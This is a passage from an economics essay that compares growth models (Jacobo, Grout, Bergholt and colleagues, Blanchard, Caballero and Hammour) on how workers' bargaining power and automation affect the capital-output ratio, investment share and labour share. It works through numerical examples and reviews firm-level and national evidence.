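Weaker institutions can also act through η. Jacobo derives η from a bargaining game in which the two sides take turns making offers and the side that can wait more easily gets more. He quotes Adam Smith's observation that most employers could live for a year or two on what they had already acquired, while few workmen could last a month without a job. Unions, minimum wages and unemployment benefits make waiting easier for workers, and Jacobo represents them through the workers' discount factor, the value workers place today on a dollar they will receive next month.

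The discount factor makes more sense as an index of how much support institutions give workers than as a literal measure of patience. If both sides are equally patient, η is 0.5. But in Jacobo's calibration for the years around 1980, the economy can't keep growing if η is above about 0.12, because profits would be too small to pay for new capital. With his separation rate of 3.4% a month and employers who don't discount the future at all, an η of 0.12 means that workers value next month's dollar at about 80 cents, and few people are that impatient month after month.

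### How profit determines capital

Firms in these models build machines from the same good they sell, so the price of a machine includes profit. The price of labour does not, because firms do not produce labour. When μ rises, machines become more expensive relative to labour.

One more dollar of capital costs the firm δ a year in depreciation, and the firm requires it to produce 1 + μ times as much:

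marginal product of capital = (1 + μ) · δ

With depreciation of 7% and μ at 10%, the last dollar of capital has to add 7.7 cents a year to output. If μ rises to 20%, it has to add 8.4 cents, so firms stop at a smaller amount of capital. Putting this condition into the general formula gives

K/Y = a · A^(σ−1) · ((1 + μ) · δ)^(−σ)

A 1% rise in 1 + μ therefore lowers both K/Y and the investment share by about σ%. The 2022 model also includes the time it takes to complete investment projects. This multiplies the required marginal product by a constant and doesn't change the direction of these results.

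In Proposition 4.5 of the 2022 paper, a permanent cut in unemployment benefits, or a permanent weakening of the institutions that support workers, raises μ, employment and the marginal product of capital. Either change lowers wages, K/Y and the investment share. If σ is below one, it also lowers labour's share of costs. Workers' share of income then falls both because costs are a smaller part of the price and because wages are a smaller part of costs.

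According to the same proposition, automation raises K/Y and the investment share but lowers wages and employment. In the formula, automation raises K/Y by raising a, but it could also change μ. In the long run, automation lowers what an extra worker produces relative to the economy's trend, while unemployment benefits stay the same, so firms and workers have less to divide, which pushes μ down. But firms still have to recover their hiring costs from each worker, so they post fewer vacancies, which pushes μ up until it covers those costs.

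The net effect on μ depends on the parameters, and Jacobo's proof assumes it is roughly zero when deriving the effect on K/Y. This is fairly safe. For example, if σ is 0.6 and automation raises a from 0.12 to 0.13, μ would have to rise from 10% to about 26% to cancel the increase in K/Y.

Proposition 5 of the 2023 paper has the same long-run results for both shocks and also gives the path of K/Y after automation. K/Y falls at first because, as in Korinek and Suh's analysis, output can respond before the economy has accumulated the extra capital. It rises above its original level only later. Since K/Y also falls when workers lose bargaining power, a fall soon after a wave of automation is little help in telling which of the two caused it.

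### What happens when both shocks occur together

The table applies the formula with σ = 0.6, the value Jacobo uses. Growth is 2%, depreciation is 7%, and A is set so that K/Y would equal a/δ if μ were zero. The last column gives the share of profit that owners must reinvest to keep capital growing at 2%, ignoring taxes and hiring costs.

| | a | μ | K/Y | I/Y | Labour share | Share of profit reinvested |
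|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.12 | 10% | 1.62 | 14.6% | 79.6% | 36% |
| Weaker workers | 0.12 | 20% | 1.54 | 13.8% | 72.6% | 18% |
| Automation | 0.13 | 10% | 1.75 | 15.8% | 78.6% | 39% |
| Both | 0.13 | 20% | 1.66 | 15.0% | 71.7% | 20% |

Doubling μ lowers K/Y by about 5%, and raising the task weight from 0.12 to 0.13 increases it by about 8%. When both happen, K/Y rises by about 3%, because the effects multiply and automation's is larger.

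The effects on the labour share differ much more in size. Weaker bargaining power reduces it by seven percentage points, and automation by only one. Together, the two shocks greatly reduce the labour share but barely change K/Y. Automation alone could also reduce the labour share from 79.6% to 71.7%, but K/Y would then rise by about 70%. K/Y therefore helps distinguish the two explanations, even though bargaining power has only a modest effect on it.

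That effect is modest partly because μ enters the formula as 1 + μ. Even if workers gained enough power to eliminate profit, K/Y would rise by only 6% from the starting point, and there would be no profits left to finance growth.

The values of μ in the table are illustrative. The 2023 model requires μ to exceed the growth rate divided by the depreciation rate, which is about 29% with the figures used here. A rise in μ from 30% to 40% lowers K/Y by 4.3%, so the effect is similar in size at values that satisfy this condition.

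### When wages decide what firms automate

Firms automate a task only when a machine is cheaper than a worker, so *a* can depend on wages, and therefore on bargaining power. If a union raised the cost of the insurance company's clerk from $45,000 to $50,000, the company would buy the computer system, which costs $48,000 a year. This would add $150,000 to the capital stock without any new invention. If the cost of the clerk later fell back to $45,000, the company would have no reason to replace the system when it wore out.

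In Jacobo's 2022 model, workers have a larger advantage over machines in some tasks than in others. Technology limits which tasks machines can do, and wages limit which tasks are profitable to automate. Firms automate up to the lower of the two limits. Solving for the wage limit with the paper's calibration gives the following values.

| μ | Tasks in which machines are cheaper than workers |
|---|---|
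| 10% | 58% |
| 20% | 42% |
| 30% | 31% |
| 40% | 22% |

If technology allows machines to do only 12% of tasks, none of these limits matters. Firms already automate everything they can, and would still do so if labour were somewhat cheaper. Weaker bargaining power then lowers K/Y only through the higher required marginal product. In this calibration, μ has to exceed about 53% before labour is cheap enough for firms to leave usable machines idle.

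Above that point K/Y becomes far more sensitive to bargaining power. A rise in μ from 55% to 60% reduces the share of tasks that machines perform from 10.7% to 7.6% and lowers K/Y by 30%. Almost all of this fall comes from firms giving tasks back to workers. New automation technology has no effect in this range, because firms aren't using all the technology they already have.

The effect of a new machine on K/Y therefore depends on wages. Firms buy it quickly where wages are high, which raises K/Y, but may not buy it where workers have little bargaining power and wages are low. A government that strengthens workers may also unintentionally increase automation, which Jacobo presents as a possible side effect of policies that reduce profitability.

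Automation may also weaken workers' bargaining power. Jacobo lists it as a possible cause, along with globalization and outsourcing. Strong unions could then encourage automation, which would later weaken the unions. If so, a rise in a and a rise in μ may not be independent shocks. The first table treats them separately, so it shows how each affects K/Y but not what caused them.

### Why don't owners compete the extra profit away?

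When μ doubles from 10% to 20% in the first table, profit rises from 5.6% to 10.8% of the capital stock. A standard growth theorist would expect this rise to be temporary, because the higher return should lead owners to save more and firms to expand, bidding up wages and cutting prices until the extra return is gone.

Hiring costs in the 2022 model can help preserve a gap between what workers produce and what they earn, even though anyone is free to post a vacancy. Firms expand only until the surplus from one more worker covers the cost of finding that worker. But the gap has to be large enough to finance growth, which requires very high hiring costs. Jacobo sets the main part of the cost of a vacancy at about 4.5 times a worker's average monthly output. He acknowledges that this is well above the usual values, under which profits would be too low for the economy to grow.

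Firms in the model acquire machines without searching or bargaining, so hiring costs don't explain the return on machines. After depreciation, the last dollar of capital returns μ·δ, which is 0.7% a year when μ is 10% and 1.4% when μ is 20%. The rest of the profit in the 10.8% figure comes from the gap between wages and what workers produce. In the standard model without long-run growth, saving would bring the net return μ·δ back to the owners' rate of impatience, so bargaining power could not change it permanently.

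In Jacobo's 2022 model, capitalists choose how many vacancies to post and how much to consume, but no condition links their consumption to the return on an additional machine. An appendix to the 2023 paper shows that μ·δ replaces the required return used in a standard model.

In defence, Jacobo argues that the standard account is circular. He takes the argument from the Italian economist Piero Sraffa, whose 1960 book *Production of Commodities by Means of Commodities* examined what we can learn about prices from technology alone. To calculate the cost of production, we need to know the price of machines. But machines are also products, so their price includes profit, and we can't calculate the cost of capital before we know how much profit there is.

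A small example shows the problem. Suppose that each dollar of output uses up 11.3 cents' worth of machinery, and that the rest of the cost is wages. Since the price is 1 + μ times the cost,

wages per dollar of output = 1/(1 + μ) − 0.113

Workers receive 79.6 cents of each dollar if μ is 10% and 72.0 cents if it is 20%. Both outcomes are consistent with the same technology and with competition between firms, so something else must determine which one occurs. Jacobo concludes that profit is a surplus over costs, which institutions divide between the two classes, and he uses wage bargaining to supply the missing equation.

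The argument shows that technology alone doesn't determine profit, but not that bargaining must, because households' patience can also supply the missing equation. Jacobo accepts that standard models with a single capital good can be consistent, but objects that their conclusions don't extend to economies with many goods. His own models have a single final good, so a standard growth theorist could replace their bargaining equation with one based on patience without contradiction. The choice between the two equations therefore depends on how owners of capital behave.

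### What owners do with the extra profit

In Jacobo's models, owners consume it. All saving comes from profits, and growth satisfies

g = s · (r − x)

where s is the share of profit, after taxes and hiring costs, that owners reinvest, r is profit divided by the capital stock, and x is taxes and hiring costs divided by the capital stock. Long-run growth g comes from new tasks and better technology, so bargaining doesn't change it. When r rises, s has to fall. In the first table, where x is zero, doubling μ reduces the reinvested share from 36% to 18%. Jacobo reports that the saving rate of US companies has also tended to move in the opposite direction to profitability.

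This is the reverse of the model of Moll and colleagues, in which a higher return leads owners to accumulate more wealth. It also reverses an older Cambridge theory, in which Nicholas Kaldor and Luigi Pasinetti used a similar equation but took capitalists' saving rate as given, so that growth and saving determined the profit rate. If owners always reinvested 36% of profit, the profit rate in the table would have to stay at 5.6% for growth to stay at 2%. Bargaining power could then not permanently change μ or K/Y.

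The fall in K/Y therefore depends on owners saving a smaller share of their profits when profits rise. This is somewhat plausible, because a company with a fixed list of investment projects can then finance them with a smaller share of its earnings and pay out the rest as dividends. But its shareholders can reinvest those dividends elsewhere, including in new competitors. Jacobo's models leave out this possibility because they have no credit and firms pay for all investment from their own retained profits. He lists credit among the features that future versions should add.

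In the abstract of a seminar talk, Jacobo reports that weaker labour institutions go with higher profitability across a sample of developed economies. This supports the first link, from bargaining to μ. But the same pattern could appear if investors required a constant return on new machines and workers shared in profits from market power. Testing the second link therefore requires knowing whether companies in those countries also use less capital per unit of output.

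Sraffa's argument also creates a difficulty for the prediction about K/Y. In Jacobo's models, higher profit reduces K/Y only because firms replace machines with workers along the aggregate production function, so K/Y would not change if σ were zero. But Jacobo regards that function as little more than an accounting relation and warns against interpreting it causally.

With many goods, even the direction of the effect is uncertain. In the debates that followed Sraffa's book, economists showed that a higher profit rate can raise the value of capital relative to output, because it changes the prices of different machines by different amounts. In *Exploitation, class income and welfare in a Sraffian economy with consumption preferences*, Montes-Rojas (2026) describes how a higher profit rate may give capitalists a larger claim on the surplus in money terms but change relative prices so much that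 they can consume less. Jacobo argues against standard theory that results from a one-good economy don't carry over to an economy with many goods. If so, his own result that weaker workers mean a lower K/Y doesn't carry over either.

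## Why do other models find no effect of bargaining power, or the opposite one?

In Jacobo's models, K/Y falls when workers lose bargaining power because owners consume the extra profit. Most growth theorists assume instead that owners keep investing until a new machine earns only the return households require. Bargaining power can then affect K/Y only by changing what a new machine earns for its owner. In some models it doesn't change those earnings, and in others a loss of bargaining power raises them, so K/Y rises.

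### When a union raises pay but not the cost of capital

In the growth model of Bergholt and colleagues, a union sells labour to firms at a markup:

wage = wage markup × Ψ · L^φ · C

The expression after the multiplication sign is the lowest wage that workers would accept for one more hour. It rises with hours worked (L) and consumption (C), because people who work or consume a lot put a higher value on free time. Ψ is a constant, and φ measures how quickly extra hours become unpleasant. With a markup of 1.2, workers earn 20% more than this minimum.

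Firms rent their capital from households, at about 14% a year in the calibration. The wage markup doesn't appear in the general formula for K/Y, and it doesn't affect any of the terms that do. M depends on competition between firms, and R depends on households' patience.

Suppose the union loses power and the wage markup falls from 1.2 to 1.1. Workers now offer more hours at any given wage, so the wage falls and firms hire more labour. With more labour per unit of capital, the return on capital rises above 14%, and households add to the capital stock until the return falls back to 14%. Capital per hour of work is then back at its original level, so an extra hour produces as much as before and the wage has fully recovered.

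In the long run the wage is unchanged and consumption grows in proportion to hours, so L^(1+φ) has to rise by the same 9% by which the old markup exceeds the new one. If φ is 3, the middle of the range that Bergholt and colleagues consider, hours, output and capital all rise by 2.2%. An economy with capital of 150 and output of 100 ends up with 153.3 and 102.2, so K/Y is still 1.5.

In the long run, a strong union in this model reduces the amount of work but doesn't raise hourly pay. The economy becomes smaller, but its capital-output ratio, investment share and labour share don't change.

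K/Y does move during the transition, because hours can rise before capital does. If all the extra hours came at once, output would rise by about 1.5% before capital grew, and K/Y would fall by about the same percentage. The investment share would then be high while capital caught up.

This neutrality result doesn't require households to supply unlimited capital at a fixed return. In Moll and colleagues' model, for example, households want a higher return when capital's share of income rises. But a lower wage markup leaves that share unchanged, so the return and K/Y stay the same. Neutrality fails if the supply of capital can't grow with the economy. If the capital stock were permanently fixed, the extra work would permanently lower K/Y.

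Bergholt and colleagues point out that bargaining power can permanently change the labour share in models where firms and workers bargain over the gains from employment, so they don't impose a zero long-run effect in their main estimates.

A less visible assumption is that firms rent capital one period at a time. Nobody has sunk money into a particular workplace when the union sets the wage, so workers cannot exploit past investment.

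### When workers can capture the return on a machine

Much real capital is hard to move once a firm has installed it. Suppose a brewery builds a bottling line that is worth little anywhere else. Before construction, the owners can refuse to go ahead unless wages leave them an adequate return. Afterwards, they can't recover most of the money they spent, and the workers can threaten to strike unless they get part of the line's earnings. Owners who expect this hold-up will build a smaller line or none at all.

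The standard treatment, Grout's (1984) *Investment and Wages in the Absence of Binding Contracts*, compares investment when a firm and a union can sign a binding wage contract beforehand with investment when they can't. Without a contract, investment is lower if the union has any power, because the firm behaves as if capital cost more than its purchase price. This implicit cost depends on the purchase price, the resale value and the union's power.

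A short calculation shows where the extra cost comes from. Let a machine cost p and have a resale value of s. If it earns v after the workers have received what they could get elsewhere, an agreement with them is worth v − s, because without one the firm would sell the machine. Workers take a share β of this gain. The owners are left with v − β(v − s), which covers the purchase price only if

v = (p − β·s) / (1 − β)

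If a machine's price p is $100 and workers' bargaining power β is 0.2, a machine with no resale value has to earn $125, of which the workers take $25 and the owners recover their $100. If the firm could resell the machine for $50, it would have to earn only $112.50, and if the firm could resell it for the full $100, there would be no hold-up. A union can therefore discourage investment more when equipment is hard to resell, like a blast furnace, than when it is easy to resell, like a fleet of vans.

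In the case with no resale value, the effective user cost is R/(1 − β), and the capital-output ratio becomes

K/Y = a · A^(σ−1) · (M·R/(1 − β))^(−σ)

Weaker bargaining power now raises K/Y. If β falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the effective user cost falls from 1.25 to 1.11 times R. With σ at 0.6, K/Y then rises by about 7%, for example from 1.5 to 1.61. If growth and depreciation don't change, the investment share rises from 13.5% to 14.5%. If the firm could recover half the price of its machines, K/Y would rise by about 4% instead.

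When workers take less, the households here build more capital until the return falls back to R, whereas Jacobo's owners keep a higher return.

Weaker hold-up is also hard to distinguish from automation. If R is 15% and M is one, the same cut in β reduces the labour share from 77.5% to 75.9%. Automation that raised K/Y by 7% would reduce it by exactly as much, so we could not tell which of the two had occurred from the capital-output ratio and the labour share alone. It would help to know whether pay at a firm rises when the firm invests.

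Several arrangements can remove the hold-up effect. The most direct is the binding contract in Grout's comparison, which fixes wages before the firm invests. Grout shows that above some high level of power, a union is worse off without such a contract, so it has reason to want one. A weaker union gains from staying free to renegotiate, so the two sides won't always agree to sign.

Workers could also pay for part of the investment, for instance by accepting low wages while the firm builds the bottling line. They would later collect a return on their own money. Ricardo Caballero and Mohamad Hammour, who modeled hold-up in a whole economy, mention this solution but doubt that it solves much of the problem. Many workers have little wealth, firms know more than workers about what an investment is worth, and either side may break its promise.

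Firms and workers who expect to deal with each other for a long time may not need a written contract. A firm can invest in stages and stop if wage demands become excessive, which gives workers a reason to hold back. This works badly for a plant that is near the end of its life or that the firm has to build all at once.

### Does it matter what the two sides bargain over?

A union may negotiate only over pay, or over both pay and the number of jobs. Bentolila and Saint-Paul (1999), in *Explaining Movements in the Labor Share*, compared the two cases and found that they affect the capital-output ratio and the labour share differently.

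If the union bargains over wages alone, the firm chooses employment, hiring until the last worker produces just enough to cover the agreed wage. A stronger union raises the wage, so firms use less labour per unit of capital and K/Y rises. The labour share rises if σ is below one and falls if it is above one.

This seems to contradict the model of Bergholt and colleagues, where, as here, the union sets the wage and firms choose employment. But Bentolila and Saint-Paul take the capital stock as given when they model bargaining. Suppose that σ is one, labour receives two-thirds of income and the wage rises by 5%. With the same machines, firms cut employment by about 14% and output by 9%, so K/Y rises by 10%. The gross return on capital falls from, say, 15% to 13.6%. If households insist on 15%, they let the capital stock shrink until K/Y returns to its original level. The rise in K/Y is permanent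 only if households accept a lower return.

If the two sides also bargain over employment, they choose the number of jobs that makes their joint income as large as possible, and then divide it. They add workers until the last one produces only what he or she could earn elsewhere. The wage itself is higher:

wage = β · (output per worker) + (1 − β) · (outside wage)

For example, if output per worker is $100,000 and the outside wage is $65,000, workers earn $72,000 when β is 0.2 and $68,500 when it is 0.1. The loss of bargaining power reduces the labour share from 72% to 68.5%. A firm with a given amount of capital still employs the same number of workers, because employment depends on the outside wage, which hasn't changed. K/Y therefore stays the same.

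But the owners' income has risen from $28,000 to $31,500 per worker, which at a K/Y of 1.5 raises their gross return from 18.7% to 21%. If households were content with 18.7%, they will now build more capital, the demand for labour will push up the outside wage, and K/Y will rise. This is Grout's result again, because owners receive 1 − β times what capital adds to output. Bentolila and Saint-Paul get an unchanged K/Y because they hold the outside wage constant, whereas K/Y rises by Grout's logic if we hold the return constant. For the long run, it is better to hold the return constant, since nothing in particular fixes the outside wage.

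Long-run K/Y therefore depends less on what the two sides bargain over than on whether a firm's own investment raises its workers' pay. An industry-wide wage is the same whether or not a brewery installs a new bottling line, so a single brewery has no reason to limit its investment. But a union that negotiates with each brewery separately can demand higher pay from one that has just invested.

The agenda still matters for interpreting data. If it covers only wages, bargaining power should not affect the labour share at a given K/Y. If it also includes employment, stronger workers should have a higher labour share at the same K/Y. Petreski and Tanevski (2023), in *'Bargain your share'*, made this kind of comparison across 23 manufacturing industries in 69 countries. Labour shares were generally higher where workers had more bargaining power, but in the formerly communist countries they were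 lower. The test is fairly weak, because it compares countries at one point in time and uses investment divided by output instead of a true capital-output ratio.

### What changes when firms have time to adjust?

A firm with a full set of machines can do little about a sudden rise in wages. As it replaces all those machines over the next twenty years, it can choose equipment that needs fewer workers. Models that include this process can produce both a rise and a fall in K/Y from the same shock.

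Blanchard's *The Medium Run* (1997) builds such a model to explain why unemployment rose in continental Europe after 1970. Firms close about 17% of the gap between their actual and desired labour-capital mix each year, so they adjust with an average delay of nearly five years. Expanding the capital stock quickly is also costly. The real interest rate is fixed at 5% and depreciation at 10%, so the profit rate has to return to 15% in the long run.

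He considered a case where workers push up the wage by 10% at any given level of employment. The table shows the results of his equations when σ is one, with employment and capital both set to 100 at the start.

| | Before | Just after | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage | 0.35 | 0.385 | 0.35 |
| Profit rate | 15% | 11.5% | 15% |
| Employment | 100 | 100 | 90.9 |
| Capital | 100 | 100 | 90.9 |
| K/Y | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

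At first workers gain at the expense of profits. Firms then reduce the number of workers per machine, which raises K/Y above 2, and low profits lead some owners to leave the market. Unemployment rises and pulls the wage back down. In the end, the wage push eliminates one job in eleven but leaves pay and K/Y unchanged. This matches the neutral result of Bergholt and colleagues, except that K/Y takes a long time to return to its starting level. A loss of bargaining power would work in reverse, with K/Y falling for some years before it recovered.

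Blanchard also studied a case in which income shifts from workers to firms because firms pay workers less than their marginal product. In his model, this permanently raises K/Y. If a worker's marginal product goes from equal to the wage to 5% above it, his equations imply that K/Y rises from 2 to 2.22 and the labour share falls from 70% to 66.7%.

The gap between workers' marginal product and their wage also lowers K/Y in Jacobo's models. But in Blanchard's model, anyone can buy a machine, hire workers to run it and collect the gap. A new machine is worth buying even if it adds only 13.5% of its value to output each year, because its owner earns another 1.5% by paying the workers less than their marginal product. Owners gain at the workers' expense with every machine they add, which is the reverse of hold-up. This result depends on new firms being able to pay the same low wages as existing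 ones without bidding wages up.

The European data show both phases. In Germany, France, Italy and Spain, capital's average share of income fell from 34% in 1970 to 31% in 1981, then rose to 41% by 1995. Labour per unit of capital fell throughout. In the United States, Canada and Britain, neither measure had much of a trend. Blanchard attributed the first phase to wages that kept rising after productivity growth had slowed. He concluded that slow adjustment could explain only part of the second, and that the rest came from either a decline in workers' bargaining power or technology that used less labour. He found that the evidence slightly favoured technology, but not by enough to settle the question.

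Caballero and Hammour (1998) find in *Jobless growth* that greater bargaining power for workers permanently raises K/Y. They argue that France's pro-labour reforms between 1968 and the mid-1980s could explain most of what followed, without any later reversal of policy. In their model, a firm can choose from a wide range of machine designs, but once it has built a machine, the number of workers it needs is fixed.

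In the model, the reforms raise the cost of dismissing a worker from 1.9 to 4.4 months' pay, unemployment benefits from 25% to 37% of the wage, and payroll charges from 26% to 39%. They also let workers capture a small part of new investment. Workers' formal share of the surplus stays at one-half, so the reforms instead change how much there is to capture and how well workers can hold out for it. The table compares long-run outcomes when firms keep their old designs with those when they can choose new ones. The investment shares are calculated from the paper's figures for investment and output.

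| | Before the reforms | After, same designs | After, new designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| K/Y | 2.54 | 2.50 | 2.85 |
| Gross I/Y | 23.4% | 22.9% | 26.0% |
| Labour share | 69.2% | 71.2% | 63.9% |
| Unemployment | 2.7% | 12.0% | 11.9% |
| Age at which firms scrap machines | 16 years | 18 years | 21 years |

If firms cannot redesign production, an increase in workers' bargaining power slightly lowers the capital-output ratio, as in Grout's analysis. If they can, the ratio rises by 12% and the labour share ends up below its original level.

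The effect reverses because what workers can capture in this model depends on the number of jobs. Dismissal costs, payroll charges and the part of the investment that workers can hold up all apply to each worker, so a firm reduces its exposure by using more machinery per worker. In Grout's case, the workers' share applies to the earnings of every machine, so the firm can reduce its exposure only by investing less.

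When each worker has more machinery, each machine adds less to output, which would normally make its owner's return too low. Owners in this model compensate by keeping machines in use for longer. They can do so because high unemployment leaves workers with poor outside options, so old equipment that would once have earned too little to cover wages stays in use.

The French data broadly fit the model. The labour share rose from about 67% in the early years to a peak of 72%, then fell to 62%. The capital-output ratio rose from around 2.5 in the early 1970s to 2.8 in the early 1990s, although high real interest rates in the 1980s should have discouraged the use of capital. The model also predicts a rise in the investment share, which did not happen. Caballero and Hammour suggest that slower growth could explain this. With their depreciation rate of 5.2%, a fall in growth from 4% to 3% would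 be enough to keep the investment share at 23.4% even if K/Y rose to 2.85.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Caballero and Hammour set the elasticity of substitution for new designs at 6, about ten times the usual economy-wide estimates. Their own regressions on French data gave estimates between zero and 0.75. They got 2.4 to 6.5 only by using what they call a very crude method to estimate how much capital and output came from new equipment. Firms surely have more choice before they build a plant than afterwards, but if the elasticity for new plants were closer to one, K/Y would rise by far less.

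The model works the same way whether reforms strengthen or weaken labour protections, so it also implies that K/Y would fall if protections weakened, because firms would gradually return to designs that use more workers. K/Y also falls in Jacobo's models, but for a different reason.

### What happens to investment at individual firms?

US state right-to-work laws can be used to study the effect of weaker unions, because they let employees in a unionised workplace refuse to pay union fees, which reduces the union's income and membership. *The economic impact of right-to-work laws* (Chava, Danis and Hsu, 2020) combines data from collective bargaining agreements with company accounts. The Mackinac Center, a Michigan free-market advocacy group, notes that the study covers five states, including Michigan.

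After the laws took effect, unionised workers' wages fell and firms increased both investment and employment. Labour-intensive firms also ended up with more labour relative to their assets. This looks more like the ordinary response to cheaper labour, in which firms expand and hire faster than they invest. The hold-up theory could also explain the rise in investment, but if weaker hold-up were the main effect, capital would have become cheaper relative to labour and firms would have used more capital per worker.

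Firms also paid higher dividends after the laws, as expected if owners consume part of what workers lose. They also reduced their debt. A firm with large interest payments has less cash for a union to claim, so firms may have borrowed partly to keep cash from unions and had less reason to do so once unions were weaker. If so, hold-up had concerned firms, even if it did not determine how much capital they used.

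In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining (2021) studied a different form of worker power, a German rule that gives workers a third of the seats on a company's supervisory board. A reform abolished the rule for smaller stock corporations founded after August 1994 but kept it for existing ones. The economists could therefore compare otherwise similar companies founded just before and just after the change.

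Worker seats had no detectable effect on wages or the labour share, and if anything they increased investment in capital, whereas a simple hold-up model predicts that they would reduce it. However, workers with a third of the seats cannot outvote the shareholders, and workers who didn't win higher pay can hardly have captured much of the return on investment. Board seats may also make hold-up less likely, because workers who see the accounts and take part in planning have more reason to trust the firm and moderate their demands. The study is good evidence that giving workers a voice needn't deter investment, but weaker evidence about the effects of their power to bargain over pay.

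The most direct test of hold-up comes from the Veneto region of Italy. In *Rent-sharing, Holdup, and Wages* (2014), David Card, Francesco Devicienti and Agata Maida matched workers' social security records with their employers' financial accounts. Suppose a firm buys a machine that adds €15,000 a year to its income and costs €15,000 a year to finance and replace. If workers bargain over everything the firm earns above their outside wage, their pay will rise. If the two sides first deduct the cost of capital, the machine leaves nothing extra to share and pay won't change.

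They found that more profitable firms paid more, although a firm with 10% more to share per worker paid well under 1% more. But bargaining in Veneto seemed to divide only what was left after the full cost of capital. Workers therefore had some power over profits, but the β in the hold-up formula that applies to a new machine was close to zero. One explanation they offer is that workers accept lower pay when the firm invests, in exchange for higher pay later. A further loss of bargaining power in such a region would barely change K/Y through hold-up.

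That result may not hold where firms and workers trust each other less or where plants are larger and harder to resell. It does show that workers can share in a firm's profits without also capturing part of what it has invested. So the ample evidence that strong unions raise wages at profitable firms doesn't establish that they raise the cost of capital.

Recent work has looked more at employment than at capital. Mengano (2025), in *Trends in Worker Bargaining Power*, finds that bargaining power has shifted towards firms in the United States and France over recent decades, and that firms have used it to hire more people than is efficient. If capital hasn't grown as fast as employment, this would tend to lower K/Y.

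### From one firm to the whole economy

Investment can rise at firms with weaker unions without raising the economy's capital-output ratio (K/Y), because output may grow just as fast as capital. If a firm's capital grows from $150 million to $165 million while its output grows from $100 million to $110 million, its K/Y stays at 1.5. Studies of union power often report investment alone, which isn't enough to tell whether the ratio changed.

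Even a complete set of firm-level ratios could be misleading about the economy's ratio, because bargaining power also affects which firms grow. Suppose half of output comes from labour-intensive firms with a K/Y of 1 and half from firms with a K/Y of 2, so that the economy's ratio is 1.5. If a right-to-work law allows the labour-intensive firms to grow by 10%, the economy's ratio falls to 1.48, although no firm has changed how it produces.

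Comparisons between firms also miss anything that affects all of them equally. When one state weakens its unions, capital can move in from other states at the going return. If the whole country weakens its unions, the capital has to come from additional saving or from abroad, and R may rise. In the models of Blanchard and of Bergholt and colleagues, K/Y returns to its old level because hiring by all firms together pushes the wage back up. A study that compares firms in the same labour market can't detect this, since the wage rises for all of them.

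Firm-level studies are much better at measuring a single step in the mechanism, such as how much of the return on a new machine goes to workers. An estimate of β from Veneto can go straight into the hold-up formula, which is then used to calculate the effect on the whole economy. The result still depends on σ and on how households save, but readers can at least see which steps are uncertain.

National data avoid these problems but have others. González (2025), in *Bargaining Shocks and the Macroeconomy*, used three events to identify changes in American workers' bargaining power. President Truman seized the steel industry in 1952 to prevent a strike, President Kennedy gave federal employees the right to bargain collectively in 1962, and President Reagan fired striking air traffic controllers in 1981. González treats the first two events as gains for workers and the third as a loss, and combines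 all three with assumptions about how bargaining, demand and technology affect output, unemployment and the labour share.

He finds that a typical increase in workers' power lowers output by 0.4 to 0.8% in the long run, while the effect on the labour share is negligible or negative. The neutral model also predicts lower output with little change in income shares. But in his estimates unemployment eventually returns to its initial level, so the lasting loss of output would have to come from shorter hours, fewer people looking for work or lower productivity. His data include neither capital nor investment, and output could fall by the same amount whether K/Y rose, fell or stayed constant.

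The table gives the long-run effect of weaker bargaining power on K/Y in each group of models. If growth and depreciation are unchanged, the investment share moves in the same direction.

| Effect on K/Y | Models | Assumption that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | Jacobo | Owners consume the extra profit instead of investing until the return falls back |
| Lower | Caballero and Hammour | What workers can capture depends on the number of jobs, so weaker workers make labour-intensive designs more attractive |
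| None | Bergholt and colleagues; Blanchard (wage push) | Pay doesn't depend on a firm's own investment, and the required return stays the same |
| Higher | Grout; Blanchard (shift of income to firms) | Each new machine earns more for its owner when workers are weaker, and owners invest until the return is back to normal |

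## Do capital adjustment costs change the long-run predictions?

Most of the models so far assume that a machine costs only its purchase price. In practice, a firm that buys a welding robot also has to program it, fence it off and perhaps stop the production line while engineers install it. These capital adjustment costs leave the direction of nearly every long-run prediction unchanged. They have more effect on how long the economy takes to reach its new steady state, and on automation when robots are harder to install than other machines.

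### Installation costs and Tobin's q

Economists usually assume that installation costs are convex, meaning that they rise more than in proportion to the amount installed. Fitting ten machines in a month disrupts a factory more than twice as much as fitting five. In one common version, only investment above or below the normal rate causes disruption:

total cost of investment = I + (c/2) · (I/K − g − δ)² · K

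Here g + δ is the steady-state rate of investment, and c determines how quickly the cost rises when firms depart from it. A firm invests until the last unit costs as much as an installed unit is worth. The value of installed capital relative to the price of new capital is called Tobin's q, after the economist James Tobin. Setting it equal to the cost of the last unit gives

I/K = g + δ + (q − 1)/c

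Suppose automation raises the task weight a. Capital is now scarce, so it earns more than usual and q rises above one. Firms invest faster than normal until the extra capital brings earnings and q back down. In the new steady state, I/K is again g + δ, and installing one more machine costs nothing extra. Firms therefore want the same K/Y as they would without adjustment costs, and c affects only how long they take to reach it.

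The predicted long-run changes may take a long time to occur. If the adjustment cost parameter c is 12 and Tobin's q rises from 1 to 1.1, annual investment rises by only 0.8% of the capital stock. At that pace, capital takes about twelve years to rise 10% above its old trend. It actually takes longer, because q falls as the new capital arrives.

### When every machine costs something to install

Installation costs can also persist in the steady state. Heer, Irmen and Süssmuth (2022), in *Explaining the Decline in the US Labor Share*, use a version in which replacing a worn-out machine is disruptive too:

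total cost of investment = I + (c/2) · (I/K)² · K

In this model, q stays above one permanently, at 1 + c · (g + δ). The calibration sets c at 12 and depreciation (δ) at 7%, and population growth (g) in 1965 is 1.7%. At these values, the last dollar of machinery costs another $1.04 to install, and the average dollar costs another 52 cents. The model's equations imply that these installation costs multiply the user cost of capital by about 1.7 and lower K/Y in the 1965 steady state from 1.55 to 0.91. The user cost rises by a smaller factor than q because having more capital makes a firm's later installations less disruptive.

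Installation costs lower the investment share from 13.5% of output to 8.0% if investment includes only spending on machines, or to 12.1% if it also includes installation.

A simpler example shows why such costs don't change the direction of other effects. Suppose that every $100 machine needs $10 of installation and that σ is 0.5. The owner has to earn a return on $110 and spend $110 to replace the machine, so the user cost is always 10% higher than it would be without installation.

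| | K/Y without installation cost | K/Y with installation cost |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.50 | 1.43 |
| Task weight a rises 10% | 1.65 | 1.57 |
| Profit wedge M rises 10% | 1.43 | 1.36 |

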